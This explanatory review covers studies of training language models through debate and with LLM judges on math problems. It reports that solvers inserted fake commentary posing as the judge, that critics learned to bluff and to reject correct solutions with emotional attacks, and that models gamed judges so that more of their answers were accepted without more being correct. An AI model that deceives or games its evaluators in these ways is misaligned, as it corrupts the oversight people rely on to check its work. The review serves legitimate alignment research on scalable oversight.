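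Without a critic, the solver learned to add commentary that appeared to come from the judge or another participant, and about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's visible assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to add this commentary, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

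### Rewards outweighed instructions

Kenton and colleagues also tested instructions that conflict with the reward by telling the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but in debate and in training without a critic it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Apparently, solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This is only a mild test, because a model told to be wrong may be much easier to correct than one that learned to deceive during earlier training.

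The critic's reward made it less honest. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that affected the answer, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It came to behave the same way when it was instead prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution.

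Some of the critic's objections were useful, such as pointing out a step the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, and these won a few votes but rarely a majority. With the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, and many of them worked.

In a commentary on the study, Kenton and colleagues add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in the preliminary runs without a word limit, where critics won almost every debate. The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critics that exceeded them. They think that critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a short limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

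The commentary compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. Under this view, the critic is allowed to lie, because after training the developers would use only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic's job is to make wrong solutions hard to defend. But the solver and critic share the same weights, so the model that people would use has also practised misleading a judge. The experiments did not test whether this practice makes the model less honest in other situations.

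Training the critic seems to have been important. When the judge compared two solutions by the same model, with no critic, the model exploited the judge even faster than when the judge saw only one solution. Preliminary debates with a critic that did not learn went no better than training without a critic. However, Wells and colleagues mention unpublished work by Arcadia Alignment suggesting that a fixed critic may do better than a trained one.

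### What happens without an opponent?

Two other studies found that models trained without a critic became more convincing but no more accurate. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems. Each model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then learned to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. In the main experiment, Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low with an answer format that suppressed reasoning. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

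The wrong answers looked tidy but contained arithmetic errors. After training, a Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to all accept an answer still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient.

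The damage depends on how often the model is wrong. Let a be the share of its answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a) × f − a × m

The first part cannot be larger than 1 − a, so if a model is right 20% of the time, its acceptance rate can exceed its accuracy by at most 80 points. Zhou observed a gap of 74 points. When the model could reason before answering and was right 84% of the time, the limit was 16 points and the observed gap was 9.

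Zhou also found a remedy for these problems. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. This works because the judge can solve school mathematics. On a problem it cannot solve, its own answer would usually be wrong, and it would reject correct solutions too. Debate is meant for such problems, where the judge needs someone else to point out the mistake.

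Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used the judge's confidence as the reward. The models in training had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges came from several families. Wang calibrated each judge's confidence on answers that the models had written before training. The models still exploited the judges, because their answers changed during training while the calibration stayed the same.

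None of the 12 combinations of model and judge raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points, which is close to what chance could produce. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, in one case from 57% to 91%. Training on correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward was the reason that model had not improved more. The smaller model did not clearly improve even when trained on correct answers.

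One of the accepted solutions is for a problem about how many pictures three people drew altogether. It correctly finds that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. A strong judge accepted it. A critic would only have to point to the last addition, which is much easier to check than the whole solution.

### Better solutions from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues trained both a solver and a critic, but their critics lowered the judge's accuracy. Both roles used Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition math questions. The solver and critic each spoke once in one format and twice in the other, and the critic always spoke last.

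The solver became more accurate in every run. Debate with the Llama judge did better than training without a critic but worse than training on correct answers. In the longer format, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. The same problem developed more slowly when the judge was a copy of the debaters' own model.

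A solver can improve while the judge gets worse because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each problem and subtracted the solver's average reward from each reward. If the critic lowers every solution's chance of winning by the same amount, the subtraction removes the effect. The solver can still learn as long as correct solutions win more often than wrong ones. The invented figures below assume that 60% of solutions are correct.

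| Stage | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | Lead of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | 90% | 50% | 74% | 40 points |
| Harsh critic | 30% | 5% | 56% | 25 points |
| Critic that always wins | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0 points |

With the harsh critic, the judge is wrong almost half the time, but a correct solution is still six times as likely to win as a wrong one. If the critic always wins, every solution earns the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from. This may be why accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues let critics write without a length limit, although they did not establish the mechanism.

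In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the solver became more truthful, in that it gave more correct answers, while the critic became more convincing and less truthful. The result is preliminary because the published runs used a single random seed and the researchers had spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than those for training without a critic.

### Why do the two debate experiments disagree?

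Both experiments trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a fixed judge, but they differed in several ways that could have affected how reliable the judge remained.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Plenty of room for the solver to improve | Mostly within the solver's ability from the start |
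| Critic's hidden reasoning | No length limit | At most 768 tokens |
| Critic's visible speech | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens, roughly 500 words or more |
| Judge during debate training | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Increasingly rejected correct solutions |

The length limits are a likely cause. One group let the critic think for as long as it needed but made it speak briefly, while the other restricted its thinking and left it much more room for rhetoric. The first arrangement favours a critic that finds a real mistake and states it plainly. Preliminary runs at Google DeepMind support this explanation, because critics dominated the debates until the researchers limited how long critiques could be.

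The difficulty of the problems may matter too. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that attacks only real mistakes can win at most 10% of its debates, and it has to mislead the judge to win more. If 70% are correct, it can win up to 30% honestly. Zhou's formula leads to the same conclusion when applied to critics. Misleading critiques raise m, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and can lower the acceptance rate by up to a, the share of all answers that are correct. When the solver is accurate, it can therefore gain little by misleading the judge, but a dishonest critic can gain a lot.

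Kenton and colleagues think the model in the other experiment was already so good at these problems that its developers had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The stronger of the two judges in that experiment also assessed solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little except confuse it. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that, with untrained debaters, the critic must be better than the judge at assessing solutions.

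Judge quality is harder to separate from these other differences. In both experiments, a weaker judge was exploited sooner. Kenton and colleagues describe exploitation as worst when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises, but weakening the judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap between it and the model.

Wang paired different models with different judges to test whether a judge's own ability or its lead in ability over the model better explains how soon it is fooled. In one comparison, a 0.5-billion-parameter model fooled a 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5-billion-parameter model fooled a 7-billion-parameter judge, although the first judge had the larger lead. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more. However, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically with only 12 combinations, and most of the judges were at least as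 strong as the models they judged, so the result is only weak evidence about supervising a stronger model.

Both experiments reward debaters only at the end of the exchange, so the timing of the reward does not explain the disagreement. It may help explain why critics in both learned to mislead. When the critic speaks last, the judge decides before anyone can expose a misleading claim. The same problem would arise if researchers measured the judge's confidence right after the critic's speech. The solver is rewarded after the critique, so the critic has a chance to point out the solver's mistakes first.

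Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time, as the NYU debaters do, or penalising a critic when the solver can show that an objection is false. Letting the solver reply may not be enough by itself. When Kenton and colleagues added a solver reply to the setup with the weakened judge, the verdicts became more reliable, but the critic kept bluffing and the solver answered with accusations and emphatic language of its own.
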